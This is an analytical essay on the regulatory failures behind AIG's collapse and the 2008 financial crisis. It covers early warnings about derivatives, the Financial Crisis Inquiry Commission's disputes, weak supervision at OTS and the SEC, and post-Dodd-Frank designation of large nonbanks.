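Derivatives were growing fastest at the least supervised dealers. Charles Bowsher (1994), the head of GAO, reported in *Financial Derivatives* that from 1990 to 1992 derivatives had grown by 41 percent at banks, 77 percent at securities firms and 100 percent at insurers. State insurance officials told GAO that their job was to keep the insurers solvent, not to oversee affiliates that dealt in derivatives. One state had the power to examine such a subsidiary but had never done so, and did not plan to unless the subsidiary had already harmed the insurer.

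GAO's *Financial Derivatives* (1994) warned that if a large dealer failed or stopped trading, several markets could seize up at once. The Federal Reserve might then have to lend to the dealer, "whether regulated or unregulated". The report's main recommendation was that Congress put all major dealers under federal supervision. It also advised against raising banks' capital charges so far that business moved to less regulated dealers, an effect Goodhart later called the boundary problem.

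SEC chairman Arthur Levitt called the report "a welcome addition" to the debate (*Statement of Arthur Levitt, Chairman, U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, 1994). Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that new rules were unnecessary because investors and rating agencies already insisted that dealers be financially sound. GAO's follow-up, *Financial Derivatives* (1996), found that many of the original concerns remained valid.

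GAO eventually closed the main recommendation as "Not Implemented". It explained that the recommendation was no longer urgent because six large securities dealers had made a voluntary agreement and no catastrophe had occurred. None of the six was an insurer, so the agreement did not cover AIG.

### Brooksley Born's questions

On May 7, 1998, the CFTC under Brooksley Born issued a concept release, a request for comments made before an agency proposes any rule. *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (CFTC, 1998) asked whether the agency's 1993 exemption for swaps still suited a market that had grown by 154 percent since the end of 1994. It sought views on clearing, capital, reporting and sales practices, among other things. The agency said it had "no preconceived result in mind" and left every existing exemption in force. Its evidence of harm mostly concerned the dealers' customers. It cited 360 substantial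 losses that GAO had counted among users of derivatives, and noted that pension funds and school districts had lost money.

The reply came "just hours" later, according to the case study *Lessons Learned?*. In *Joint Statement by Treasury Secretary Robert E. Rubin, Federal Reserve Board Chairman*, Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt (1998) expressed "grave concerns", questioned the CFTC's jurisdiction and worried about the legal status of existing swaps. The legal worry had some basis, since an official inquiry might encourage a losing party to challenge its swap in court. The statement did not discuss whether dealers could pay what they owed.

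Officials also worried that the derivatives market "could flee to London", according to notes of an April 1998 meeting published in POGO's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*. Jim Leach, who chaired the House Banking Committee, said the CFTC's concept release smacked of "costly new regulation" and that the CFTC had less financial expertise than the agencies opposing it, InvestmentNews reported. The Securities Industry Association's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Concept Release* (1998), a comment letter from dealers, also opposed the CFTC.

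That July, *Testimony of Brooksley Born, Chairperson, Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (Born, 1998) objected to a House bill that would have stopped the commission (CFTC) from acting in market emergencies. Two months later the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which had enormous swap positions, nearly failed, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York organised a private rescue. In October Congress still barred the CFTC from writing new rules on swaps until the following March, and the derivatives act of 2000 then removed most swaps from the agency's jurisdiction.

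It is uncertain whether Born's inquiry would have restrained AIGFP. A clearing house would very likely have refused protection on multi-sector CDOs, because each contract was different and the slices rarely traded. Capital rules or routine reports could have made more difference, but the CFTC had only asked about them.

### Credit booms and collateral spirals

In 2003, Claudio Borio and William White, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, gave a broader warning. *Whither Monetary and Financial Stability?* argued that low inflation did not make finance safe, because credit and asset prices could push each other up for years without raising consumer prices. They cited past banking crises in many countries, which had often followed such booms. They wanted supervisors to make banks build up capital in good times, and they wanted central banks to raise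 interest rates sooner.

Greenspan had given the standard reply a year earlier, that it was very difficult to identify a bubble before it burst and preferable to limit the damage afterwards. Borio and White's argument also gave supervisors little idea of which firms to examine.

Warren Buffett was more specific in his 2002 letter to shareholders of Berkshire Hathaway, his holding company. The letter, best known for calling derivatives "financial weapons of mass destruction", also described how a dealer could fail. A rating agency downgrades a company, its contracts require it to hand over collateral at once, and the resulting shortage of cash leads to more downgrades. Buffett knew the business because Berkshire had bought General Re, one of the three insurers on GAO's list. After ten months of winding down its derivatives unit, General Re still had 14,384 contracts with 672 counterparties.

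Greenspan took the opposite view in a May 2003 speech, saying that the benefits of derivatives had "materially exceeded the costs". Berkshire itself later sold long-term options on stock indexes, but on terms that seldom required it to post collateral.

### Gramlich on lending, Rajan on pay

Around 2000, Federal Reserve governor Edward Gramlich privately suggested to Greenspan that examiners be sent into banks' mortgage affiliates. Greenspan opposed the idea, and Gramlich did not take it to the full board. Greenspan later said that examiners might not have found much and that he had not wanted to reduce credit for poorer borrowers. Gramlich, too, saw benefits in this lending, and in a 2004 speech he judged the growth of subprime mortgages good on balance, despite the foreclosures.

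By 2007 Gramlich was stressing that lenders without any federal supervisor had made more than half of subprime loans. His proposal concerned only banks' affiliates, so it would not have covered those lenders. He worried mainly about families losing their homes, and much less about losses to the banks and insurers that held the securities.

Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, presented *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* at the Federal Reserve's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2005. He argued that investment managers had strong reasons to take risks that rarely go wrong. Suppose a manager sells protection for $1 million a year and has a 2 percent chance each year of losing $100 million. The expected loss is $2 million a year, twice the fee. Yet the manager has an 82 percent chance of going ten years without a loss and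 looking skilful.

Rajan's examples included insurers that sold protection against corporate defaults. He also presented evidence that banks had not become safer by selling loans, and warned that banks might stop lending to one another if nobody knew who had taken the losses. His main remedy was to make managers keep some of their pay at risk for longer.

Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the premise of Rajan's paper "largely misguided". He compared modern finance to air travel, which is worth having despite its occasional spectacular accidents, and he feared that Rajan's argument would encourage bad regulation. The comparison depended on someone investigating the accidents and checking the aircraft, but there was little such oversight of AIGFP's swaps.

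### Inside AIG

In August 2007, two weeks after Goldman Sachs asked AIGFP for $1.8 billion of collateral, Joseph Cassano spoke of not losing a dollar on the mortgage swaps. Berkelmans, an economist at the Lowy Institute, thinks the remark perhaps embodies the hubris of the period.

Cassano told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had meant actual losses, not falls in estimated value. Even by that measure, he was too confident. Berkelmans, drawing on McDonald and Paulson, puts the losses on the securities behind the swaps at $10 billion or more. The remark also didn't account for collateral calls, the more urgent danger.

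Joseph St. Denis, a former SEC enforcement accountant, joined AIGFP in 2006 to improve its accounting. He later told Congress that he was alarmed to learn of the collateral demands. By his account, Cassano said he had kept St. Denis away from valuing the swaps because he would "pollute the process". St. Denis resigned in October 2007 and explained his reasons to AIG's chief internal auditor. He objected to how the unit was handling the valuation but did not forecast the size of the losses.

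AIGFP had reduced its estimated losses by adjusting for the difference between the prices of bonds and the prices of protection on them. In February 2008 AIG's outside auditors disallowed the adjustment for lack of evidence, which substantially increased the reported loss, and found a material weakness in AIG's controls. Cassano called that finding surprising, because the auditors had known about the adjustment since November. AIGFP had decided to stop covering subprime CDOs about two years earlier, so the auditors' actions could at most have prompted AIG to hedge or raise cash sooner.

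### How close the warnings came

Other confident warnings of the period proved wrong. In 2005 the economists Nouriel Roubini and Brad Setser argued that foreign central banks might stop financing the US trade deficit, perhaps in 2005 or 2006, causing the dollar to plunge and American interest rates to jump. In late 2008, investors fled into dollars and Treasury bonds instead.

Greenspan warned Congress in 2004 that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had become dangerously large. He was right, but he worried most about how they hedged changes in interest rates, and the government took them over in September 2008 because of mortgage losses.

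| Warning | Right risk? | Right place? | Right mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 1994 | Yes: a dealer's failure forces a rescue | Yes: insurers' affiliates, with AIG listed | Partly: it feared a halt in trading more than collateral calls |
| Born, 1998 | Partly: mostly losses by users | Yes: swaps outside the CFTC's rules | No: the release set out no path to a crisis |
| Gramlich, from 2000 | Partly: harm to borrowers | Yes: lightly supervised lenders | Partly: bad lending, but not the run that followed |
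| Buffett, 2002 | Yes: a dealer runs out of cash | Yes: dealers such as General Re's | Yes: downgrades and collateral calls |
| Borio and White, 2003 | Yes: a credit boom despite low inflation | No particular firms | Partly: credit and asset prices |
| Greenspan, 2004 | Yes: failure of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Yes | No: interest-rate hedging |
| Rajan, 2005 | Yes: rare, large losses | Partly: investment managers, insurers and banks | Partly: a freeze between banks, but the role of pay is disputed |
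| Roubini and Setser, 2005 | No: a dollar crash | No: foreign central banks | No |

Buffett's letter came closest to describing AIG's failure, but he did not predict that mortgages would trigger it. None of these warnings covered AIG's securities lending. The table also makes the people in it look more perceptive than they may have been, because the warnings people still remember are the ones that proved right. In 2005 an official would have had to pick them out from many others that sounded just as plausible.

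### Lobbying and pay

Financial firms had obvious reasons to resist new rules, and they helped to write the alternatives. GAO measured dealers against standards that the Group of Thirty, a body of bankers, officials and academics, had published in 1993. Robert Mackay directed that project and also advised the swap dealers' trade association, according to the biographical note in *Regulating Derivatives* (Culp and Mackay). *A Fistful of Dollars* (Igan, Mishra and Tressel, 2011) found that lenders that lobbied on mortgage laws made riskier loans and that more of those loans later went bad. This is consistent with lobbying to protect bad lending, but risky lenders may simply have had more reason to lobby. Industry pressure also does not fully explain the reply to Born, because the officials who signed it were concerned about legal certainty as well.

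If managers in the mortgage business had known that a crash was coming and kept quiet to protect their bonuses, they should have been careful with their own money. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* by comparing the home purchases of 400 mid-level securitization managers with those of stock analysts and lawyers who had no connection to housing. From 2004 to 2006 the managers were more likely than the others to buy a second home or move to a more expensive one. They were also slow to sell when prices fell, and their housing investments did worse.

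The evidence covers mid-level staff, not chief executives, and someone who gets a large bonus may buy a bigger house whatever they think of the market. Still, a manager who expected a crash would have had good reason to wait before buying. Pay could also have made people reluctant to question a belief that was earning them money.

Rajan's account does not easily explain why AIGFP sold the swaps, because AIGFP's pay plan was close to what he recommended. Highly paid employees generally had to leave up to 45 percent of their pay in the business, where later losses could wipe it out. Cassano testified that they usually received it over four to six years.

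### The price fall that analysts thought unlikely

Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, argue that investors understood subprime loans well and were wrong mainly about house prices. Their evidence includes the Lehman Brothers forecast of August 2005, which covered five scenarios:

| House prices | Probability | Forecast loss on the pool |
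|---|---|---|
| Rise 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| Rise 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Growth slows to 5% a year | 50% | 5.6% |
| Flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

Weighting each loss by its probability gives an average of 6.0 percent. If the analysts had kept the same loss forecasts but given the worst case a 50 percent chance and the middle case 5 percent, the average would have been 11.2 percent.

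The worst case would also have been disastrous for CDOs. Suppose the middle slice of each mortgage pool bears the pool's losses between 5 and 20 percent. If every pool lost 17.1 percent, those slices would lose about four-fifths of their value. If a CDO held only such slices, and 40 percent of its own securities ranked below its super-senior slice, the super-senior slice would lose about two-thirds of its value. AIGFP's CDOs also held other debts, so their losses would have been smaller. But an analyst could have seen the danger without a new theory of mortgage default, by taking the worst case seriously and calculating its effect on the CDOs.

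Beliefs about house prices help explain why people ignored warnings about subprime loans, but not why they discounted the warnings from GAO and Born, which came before the housing boom and were not about mortgages.

### Private discipline and missing data

Greenspan's answer to GAO depended on private firms policing one another. One dealer told GAO that its own credit checks were stricter than any a regulator might reasonably impose. Insurers' affiliates and state regulators said that the affiliates voluntarily held capital against their derivatives. That assurance later proved unreliable at AIGFP, because AIG set aside no capital when it booked the swaps on CDOs.

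The buyers protected themselves with collateral terms, but these put little pressure on AIG until it was already in trouble. In October 2008 Greenspan told Congress he was in "shocked disbelief" that lenders had failed to protect their shareholders.

Outsiders also lacked information. GAO had asked regulators to build a shared, central record of how much the big dealers owed one another. The agencies improved their own data but rejected the central record, saying they already shared information informally and a useful database would cost too much. Missing data is a good explanation for the failure to notice AIGFP's position, but a weaker one for subprime lending, since commercial databases covered about half of those loans.

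### What the Federal Reserve discussed

The Federal Reserve publishes transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after five years, so researchers can check what officials said before the crisis. *Seeing Like the Fed* (Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz, 2017) analysed these transcripts and found that officials saw the economy mainly through macroeconomic models, which gave them little help in connecting falling house prices with securitization and the risk of a financial collapse. *What Were They Thinking?* (Golub, Kaya and Reay, 2015) put more weight on the Fed's routines and its confidence that it could limit the damage after a bubble burst.

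Transcripts of a special session in June 2005 show that Federal Reserve economists considered a fall in house prices and discussed estimates that houses might be about 20 percent overpriced. They expected the economy to cope with a correction, partly because the fall in share prices after 2000 had destroyed more wealth than a housing correction would. But most shareholders had not borrowed to buy their shares, whereas homebuyers had taken out mortgages, and banks and insurers had borrowed again to hold securities backed by those mortgages.

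## From 2009: did the perimeter fail, or supervision inside it?

In May 2009 Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. According to HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable*, it interviewed more than 700 witnesses and held 19 days of public hearings. In January 2011 the six members appointed by Democratic leaders signed the report, but the four Republican appointees wrote two dissents.

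### What the commissioners disagreed about

The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission blamed both the perimeter and the supervisors, without saying which failure mattered more. It wrote that thirty years of deregulation had left shadow banking and privately traded derivatives without proper oversight, and it called the derivatives act of 2000 a turning point. But it rejected the view that regulators had lacked power. It argued that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could have made the big investment banks hold more capital, that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York could have restrained Citigroup, and that the Federal Reserve could have set standards for mortgages.

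In *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, three of the dissenters, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, complained that the majority had listed everything that went wrong instead of explaining the crisis. They named ten causes, including cheap foreign capital, a housing bubble, careless credit ratings, and firms that bet heavily on housing with little capital and overnight funding. In *Testimony before the House Committee on Financial Services*, Thomas (2011) called the ten individually necessary and together sufficient. If each was necessary, removing any one would have prevented the crisis, but nobody can test that on a single crisis.

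Hennessey and colleagues' comparison of firms is more useful. Commercial banks, investment banks and insurers all got into trouble in the United States, and so did banks in ten European countries, some of which had much stricter supervision. They conclude that a firm's legal form and regulator mattered less than its bets on housing. They distinguish contagion, in which one firm's failure weakens another, from a common shock, which they liken to food poisoning. If many firms hold the same bad mortgages, extending supervision to the remaining firms helps only if supervisors object to the mortgages.

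The comparison doesn't rule out regulation as a cause, though, because countries can share a bad rule. As the dissenters themselves point out, banks on both sides of the Atlantic followed international capital standards that favoured highly rated debt.

Wallison (2011), the fourth Republican appointee, argued in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Dissenting Statement* that there had been no significant financial deregulation in thirty years. A 1991 law had made bank supervision much stricter, and banks failed anyway. In his view, the crisis would not have happened without government housing policy.

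### Supervised banks that failed

Washington Mutual, which had $307 billion of assets, was the largest bank failure in American history. Its supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), also oversaw AIG's parent. A Senate investigation reported in 2011 that OTS examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008, but that OTS had not forced it to improve its lending. Wallison is right that a strict law failed to save the bank, but OTS hardly enforced that law.

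OTS also supervised IndyMac, a California thrift that failed in July 2008. That May, an OTS official let IndyMac count $18 million of new capital as if the money had arrived before the end of March, which kept the thrift officially "well capitalized" for another quarter.

Wachovia had three federal supervisors, and Hennessey and colleagues use it as their main example of a closely regulated bank that suffered a run. In 2006 the Federal Reserve approved Wachovia's purchase of Golden West, a thrift that specialised in mortgages on which borrowers could pay less than the interest due.

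Citigroup's chief executive told the commission that he would not have paid attention to $40 billion of highly rated mortgage securities. The Federal Reserve later acknowledged that it had not monitored Citibank adequately as far back as 2005. *An Autopsy of the U.S. Financial System* (Levine, 2010) reports that the Fed did not correct this even when the bank's condition worsened in 2008.

Britain's Northern Rock depended on investors to buy or fund its mortgages, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money in September 2007 after those investors pulled back. That June, its supervisor, the Financial Services Authority, had let the bank calculate its capital requirement with its own models, and the bank had responded by raising its dividend. The authority later concluded in an internal review that its supervision of the bank had been inadequate.

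The criticism that Washington Mutual's supervisor was weak does not rest on hindsight, because examiners recorded the bank's problems at the time.

### Countrywide chooses a regulator

Countrywide was the country's biggest mortgage lender. Until March 2007, the Federal Reserve supervised its parent company and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervised its bank. Countrywide then turned the bank into a thrift, which made the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) the supervisor of both. OTS lived on fees from the firms it oversaw, so it had a reason to welcome such a large one. The commission's majority described the freedom to choose a regulator as "a race to the weakest supervisor".

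Countrywide switched supervisors too late for the change to explain its loans. Its executives had recognised in September 2004 that many of these loans could have "catastrophic consequences", and it made most of its riskiest loans while the Federal Reserve and the Comptroller were in charge. New Century stopped taking applications in the same month that Countrywide switched. But the episode suggests why a supervisor might hesitate to be strict, since a bank it annoyed could move to another supervisor and pay its fees there.

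### The SEC's voluntary program

The five largest American investment banks had no supervisor for their parent companies until 2004, when the SEC offered to let each firm's brokerage arm calculate its capital requirement with its own models if the firm accepted SEC supervision of the whole group. The firms wanted this partly because the European Union required foreign groups to have a group-wide supervisor, the same rule under which French officials accepted OTS for AIG. All five joined, but no law required them to stay.

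The majority of the commissioners wrote that under this arrangement the SEC could have required more capital and stopped risky practices. Hennessey and colleagues dissented, writing that no regulator could force the firms to do anything about their capital or cash. Formally, the dissenters have the better argument, since a firm could have left the program. But it would then have lost the lighter capital rule and its standing in Europe, and the SEC never found out how much a firm would have conceded to keep them. The SEC's inspector general reported in September 2008 that staff had noticed how much Bear Stearns had borrowed and how heavily it had invested in mortgage securities, but had not acted to limit either.

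Bear Stearns ended 2007 with $11.8 billion of equity and $383.6 billion of liabilities, including up to $70 billion of overnight borrowing. A 3 percent fall in the value of its assets would have wiped out its equity. It still met the program's capital standard until it collapsed in March 2008. Days before the collapse, the SEC's chairman expressed "comfort about the capital cushions" at the big investment banks. A compulsory program with the same standard would probably not have saved it.

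### Money funds

Hennessey and colleagues think most accounts understate the part played by the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund that held Lehman Brothers' debt. After Lehman went bankrupt in September 2008, the fund's shares fell below $1. Investors who had left early got all their money back, leaving the loss to those who remained. Investors then withdrew more than $300 billion from similar funds, which stopped renewing companies' commercial paper. The companies all drew on their emergency bank credit lines at about the same time, which left the banks less to lend to others.

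Money funds had no prudential supervisor and didn't have to hold capital against losses, but the SEC regulated what they could buy. It tightened those rules in 2010 without a new law, so it had already had the power to fix at least part of the weakness.

### OTS and Peirce on AIG

AIG's supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), defended itself to Congress's bailout monitors by pointing to the limits of its power. Finn testified that companies under other supervisors held about 85 percent of AIG's capital, and that OTS had never had authority to protect the financial system as a whole. He asked Congress for a federal supervisor that could impose capital requirements and restrict business at affiliates that, like AIG Financial Products, had no regulator of their own.

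His request implies that OTS could not do these things itself. But he also said that OTS examined whole groups, rated their capital, risk management and cash, and from 2006 held annual meetings with AIG's other supervisors. Peirce adds that OTS kept moving responsibility for AIG between its divisions and had too few suitable examiners. OTS planned an in-depth review of the derivatives unit's subprime exposure for 2008, and more legal power would not have brought that review forward by two years.

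Peirce counts more than 400 regulators with authority over some part of AIG and argues that the company needed better risk management, not another regulator. She thinks the government should have let it fail so that its businesses could pass to owners who would run them better. The losses in AIG's state-regulated insurers support her first point, but they don't show that markets would have disciplined AIG. Buyers of its swaps had relied on its AAA rating for years and began demanding cash only after prices had fallen.

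Hennessey and colleagues defend the rescue by arguing that an unnecessary bailout would only waste public money, while wrongly letting AIG fail, a day after Lehman's bankruptcy, might bring down the financial system. Peirce could answer that officials can make this argument in every panic, and that firms will take more risk if they expect a rescue.

### The cases side by side

The amounts in this table are not comparable with one another, because they mix losses, guarantees and loans that borrowers later repaid.

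| Case | Situation | Loss or rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | Power unused | $45 billion of government capital, plus guarantees on about $300 billion of assets |
| Wachovia | Power unused | Federal offer to cover losses above $42 billion; Wells Fargo then bought it without aid |
| Washington Mutual | Power unused | No cost to deposit insurance; its buyer wrote down the loans by about $31 billion |
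| IndyMac | Power unused | About $10.7 billion for deposit insurance, as estimated in 2009 |
| Northern Rock | Power unused | About £27 billion of emergency loans at the peak |
| Countrywide | Power unused, by successive regulators | Bank of America agreed to buy it for $4 billion |
| Bank-sponsored conduits | Power unused | $68 billion to $204 billion, if assets lost 5 to 15 percent |
| Independent mortgage lenders | No power to supervise them federally | $35.1 billion of creditors' claims on New Century alone |
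| Money funds | No power over capital, as the SEC then read its role | Guarantee on more than $3 trillion, with no payouts |
| Investment banks | No power to compel the parent companies | $29 billion Federal Reserve loan for Bear Stearns; Lehman bankrupt |
| AIG's swaps | Power split, and OTS's share unused | More than $180 billion committed to AIG as a whole |
| AIG's securities lending | Power split among states, and used late | About $21 billion lost by US life insurers in 2008 |

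Most of the cases fall under unused power, but that category favors the view that supervision failed, because almost every agency has some authority that it could, in hindsight, have stretched to cover a problem. OTS needed only to act on its own findings to issue an order to Washington Mutual. An order restricting AIG's swaps in 2005 would have been much harder to justify. Even the independent lenders are not purely a case of missing power, because the Federal Reserve could have banned the worst loan terms for every lender.

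### Rules that made things worse

Levine argues that regulators wrote rules that encouraged risk and kept them after learning of the damage, an explanation that fits none of the three situations well. In 1975, for instance, the SEC began to base capital requirements for securities firms on the ratings of a few approved agencies. Bank and insurance regulators did the same. Almost anyone selling a bond then had to pay for a rating from one of those agencies, however poor the agency's record. Moody's operating margin averaged 53% between 2000 and 2007.

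His other main example is a 1996 Federal Reserve decision that let banks hold less capital against loans covered by credit default swaps. Levine (2010), in *The Governance of Financial Regulation*, asks why the Federal Reserve did not withdraw the concession when it began to worry about the sellers of protection. But withdrawing it would have done little about AIG's own capital-relief swaps, because most of the buyers were European banks.

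Levine concedes that his *Autopsy* contains no new data and draws on journalism, official documents and other people's research. His claim that officials knew what their policies were doing is convincing for Citibank, where the Federal Reserve admitted its failure, but less convincing for the system as a whole. Transcripts of Federal Reserve meetings suggest that officials knew many of the separate facts but did not see how they fitted together.

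He proposes a new agency, the "Sentinel", which could demand any information from regulators and would report on their policies every year, but could not make rules. It might have helped with the rating agencies, whose conflicts of interest were public knowledge, but Congress might not have listened. The auditors who warned about AIG in 1994 were also independent of the regulators.

### Was it housing policy?

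Wallison's case rests on a count of 27 million subprime and other risky mortgages, half of all American home loans, compiled by his colleague Edward Pinto. He complained that the commission's staff never showed this research to the other members. Wallison (2011), in *Dissent from the Majority Report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, shows who bore the risk on these loans:

| Who bore the risk | Loans | Amount owed |
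|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | 12 million | $1.8 trillion |
| Federal Housing Administration and other federal agencies | 5 million | $0.6 trillion |
| Lenders under community lending law and housing programs | 2.2 million | $0.3 trillion |
| Everyone else, including Wall Street securities | 7.8 million | $1.9 trillion |

On these figures, government policy accounts for 71 percent of the loans and 59 percent of the money. But the count treats very different loans as equally risky. The commission found that, among borrowers with credit scores below 660, 6.2 percent of the loans Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had bought or guaranteed were seriously behind on payments at the end of 2008, compared with 28.3 percent of those in private securities. If those rates held across Wallison's table, about 740,000 of Fannie and Freddie's 12 million loans would be seriously behind, and about 2.2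 million of the 7.8 million in the last row. This is only a rough check, because the rates come from one group of borrowers, but it reverses the impression the table gives.

Securities guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also kept most of their value, so they did not cause the losses that sank other firms. The two companies themselves had needed $151 billion from the Treasury by September 2010. Housing policy helps explain why they needed that money much better than it explains what happened at Bear Stearns or AIG.

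Wallison also treats credit default swaps as a minor matter, because AIG was the only company known to have failed over them and the commission found no large losses at other firms from Lehman's swaps. But the specialist bond insurers had also sold swaps on CDOs, and Hennessey and colleagues list them among the failures. Still, Wallison has a point that there is little evidence that swaps spread losses from firm to firm, though the government's rescue of AIG prevented the most obvious test.

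### Canada and Spain

No large Canadian bank failed or needed government capital. One federal agency supervised the big banks and the securities firms they owned, and it limited each bank's total assets to about 20 times its capital. Canada also had few subprime loans, and its house prices fell only briefly, so its banks never faced the same strain as U.S. banks.

Canada did have a failure outside the perimeter. In August 2007 investors stopped renewing about C$32 billion of commercial paper from conduits that the big banks had not sponsored. Many of the guarantees on this paper covered only a general market breakdown, and banks refused to pay. Investors could not access their money until 2009, but the losses did not endanger the banks.

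Spain's banks avoided losses on conduits because Spain had closed the gap in capital rules that made conduits attractive to American and other European banks. Spain also made banks set money aside in good years for later losses. But its supervised savings banks still financed a property boom by lending heavily to developers, and in 2012 and 2013 Spain borrowed about €41 billion from European rescue funds to repair its banks.

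### How much each account explains

The shares of blame can't add up to 100 percent, because one loan could pass through several failures. New Century might make a mortgage that no federal examiner saw, an investment bank in a voluntary supervision program might package it, and a conduit backed by Citigroup might buy the resulting securities. Better oversight at any of those stages could have reduced the loss.

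Gaps in the perimeter best explain how fast the crisis spread. In *The Real Effects of Disrupted Credit* (2018), Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the crisis, compared several measures of financial stress. The panic in short-term funding and securitized credit predicted the fall in output and jobs better than house prices or the condition of banks did. Much of that funding came from outside the banks. But the result also helps justify the rescues he led, and panics are hard to separate from the bad loans that start them.

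Weak supervision explains more of the failures of individual firms, and newer research suggests that supervision matters even when the rules stay the same. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares similar banks that received different amounts of supervisory attention because some ranked among the largest in their Federal Reserve district. The banks with more attention had less risky loans, and their growth and profits were no lower. *The Death of a Regulator* (Granja and Leuz) studies thrifts that passed to stricter supervisors after Congress abolished OTS. Those thrifts increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10 percent, which suggests that tougher examiners can improve how a bank is run rather than just make it lend less. Neither study shows that better examiners would have prevented a nationwide crash in house prices.

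The common shock the dissenters describe explains why so many different firms failed within weeks of each other, but not why supervisors on two continents let them all make the same bet.

Better evidence on loans could still change the balance between these accounts. The commission reported that in neighbourhoods where community lending law applied to banks, their loans were half as likely to default as similar loans by independent lenders. An earlier study of securitized loans had found that more heavily regulated lenders made worse loans. If a larger comparison of similar borrowers, in the same places and years, found that supervised lenders' loans performed much better, the case for a wider perimeter would be considerably stronger. A finding of no difference would shift more of the blame to supervisors.

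Examination records could also settle much of this question. The files on Washington Mutual are strong evidence of failed supervision because they show problems that OTS staff had found and could have acted on. Records of officials trying to restrain a firm but being stopped by the law would be equally strong evidence that the perimeter failed.

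## 2010 to 2026: federal supervision of large nonbanks after AIG

The Dodd-Frank Act, signed on July 21, 2010, changed the law in several areas where AIG had escaped effective supervision. Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) and moved its authority over companies that own thrifts to the Federal Reserve. A company could avoid that authority by not owning a thrift, so Congress also created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which can put a large nonbank under Federal Reserve supervision whether or not it owns one. Congress also undid most of the exemption it had granted to swaps in 2000.

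### Margin on swaps

The Dodd-Frank Act divides oversight of swaps between the CFTC and the SEC, with the SEC overseeing those on a single security, such as a slice of a CDO. Major dealers have to register and meet capital requirements. Many standard swaps have to go through a clearing house, which collects cash from both sides at the start of a contract and again as the price moves. The act also bars states from regulating swaps as insurance.

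AIGFP's swaps on multi-sector CDOs were too individual for a clearing house. The margin rules for uncleared swaps, which US bank supervisors adopted in 2015, would have mattered more. A bank that deals in swaps now has to collect initial margin from other big dealers, meaning cash or safe securities that cover possible future losses. The standard schedule sets this at 5 percent of face value for credit contracts of two to five years, with an allowance of up to $50 million for each trading partner. For the protection that Société Générale bought from AIGFP, that comes to:

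$18.6 billion × 5% − $50 million = $880 million

If AIGFP earned 0.1 percent a year on these contracts, its fees were $18.6 million a year, and it would have had to post about 47 years of fees as collateral before any price had fallen. AIG would still have owned the money, but if raising it cost 1 percentage point more than it earned, the extra $8.8 million a year would have used up almost half the fees. Dealers can use an approved model instead of the schedule, and the collateral requirement might have been far lower under a model fitted to house prices before 2006.

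### How a designation works

The council has ten voting members. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and the others are the heads of eight federal agencies and an independent member with insurance expertise. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) sets out two legal grounds for designating a company. Either the company's financial distress could threaten the stability of the US financial system, or its size, connections or mix of activities could do so even without distress.

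1. The council's staff study the company, using public and regulatory records and then information from the company itself.
2. The council votes on a proposed designation. This needs two-thirds of the voting members then serving, including the Treasury secretary.
3. The company has 30 days to ask for a hearing, which the council must schedule within another 30 days. The council then has 60 days to take a final vote, which needs the same majority.
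4. The company has 30 days to sue. A federal court can cancel the designation if it finds the decision "arbitrary and capricious", for instance because the council ignored an important part of the problem.
5. The council reviews the designation every year and can lift it by a two-thirds vote.

In an emergency the council can skip the notice and hearing before it designates a firm.

### Four firms designated, none left

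| Firm | Designated | Released | How it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Divided council vote |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council vote after it sold most of its businesses |
| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote after a new analysis |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court judgment |

GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, had relied heavily on commercial paper. In April 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of the business. By the time the council removed GE Capital's designation, the company had cut its assets by more than half and greatly reduced its short-term funding. Designation may have given General Electric a reason to shrink the business, although it also wanted to concentrate on manufacturing. Wells Fargo bought some of the loans, but a Canadian pension investor bought the unit that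 lent to companies owned by private equity firms, an early step in the growth of private credit.

The council ended Prudential's designation even though the company's assets had grown from about $710 billion at the end of 2012 to about $830 billion at the end of 2017. It based the decision partly on a new assessment of how Prudential's distress would affect other firms. The Federal Reserve had begun work on capital rules for designated insurers but never finished them, so these years are a poor test of what such supervision could do.

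### The MetLife judgment

MetLife sued the council in January 2015, and Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington ruled for the company on March 30, 2016. She found that the council had changed its approach without admitting the change. In its 2012 guidance, the council had said it would assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but in MetLife's case it assumed distress and asked what would follow.

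Collyer also faulted the council's estimate of the harm that MetLife's financial distress would cause. The council had added up other firms' exposures to MetLife without working out how much they would lose, or whether those losses would seriously weaken them. A bank that is owed $1 billion and holds $900 million of collateral stands to lose far less than $1 billion. Finally, the council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. Collyer held that it had to consider this cost, relying on a 2015 Supreme Court decision about power plant emissions.

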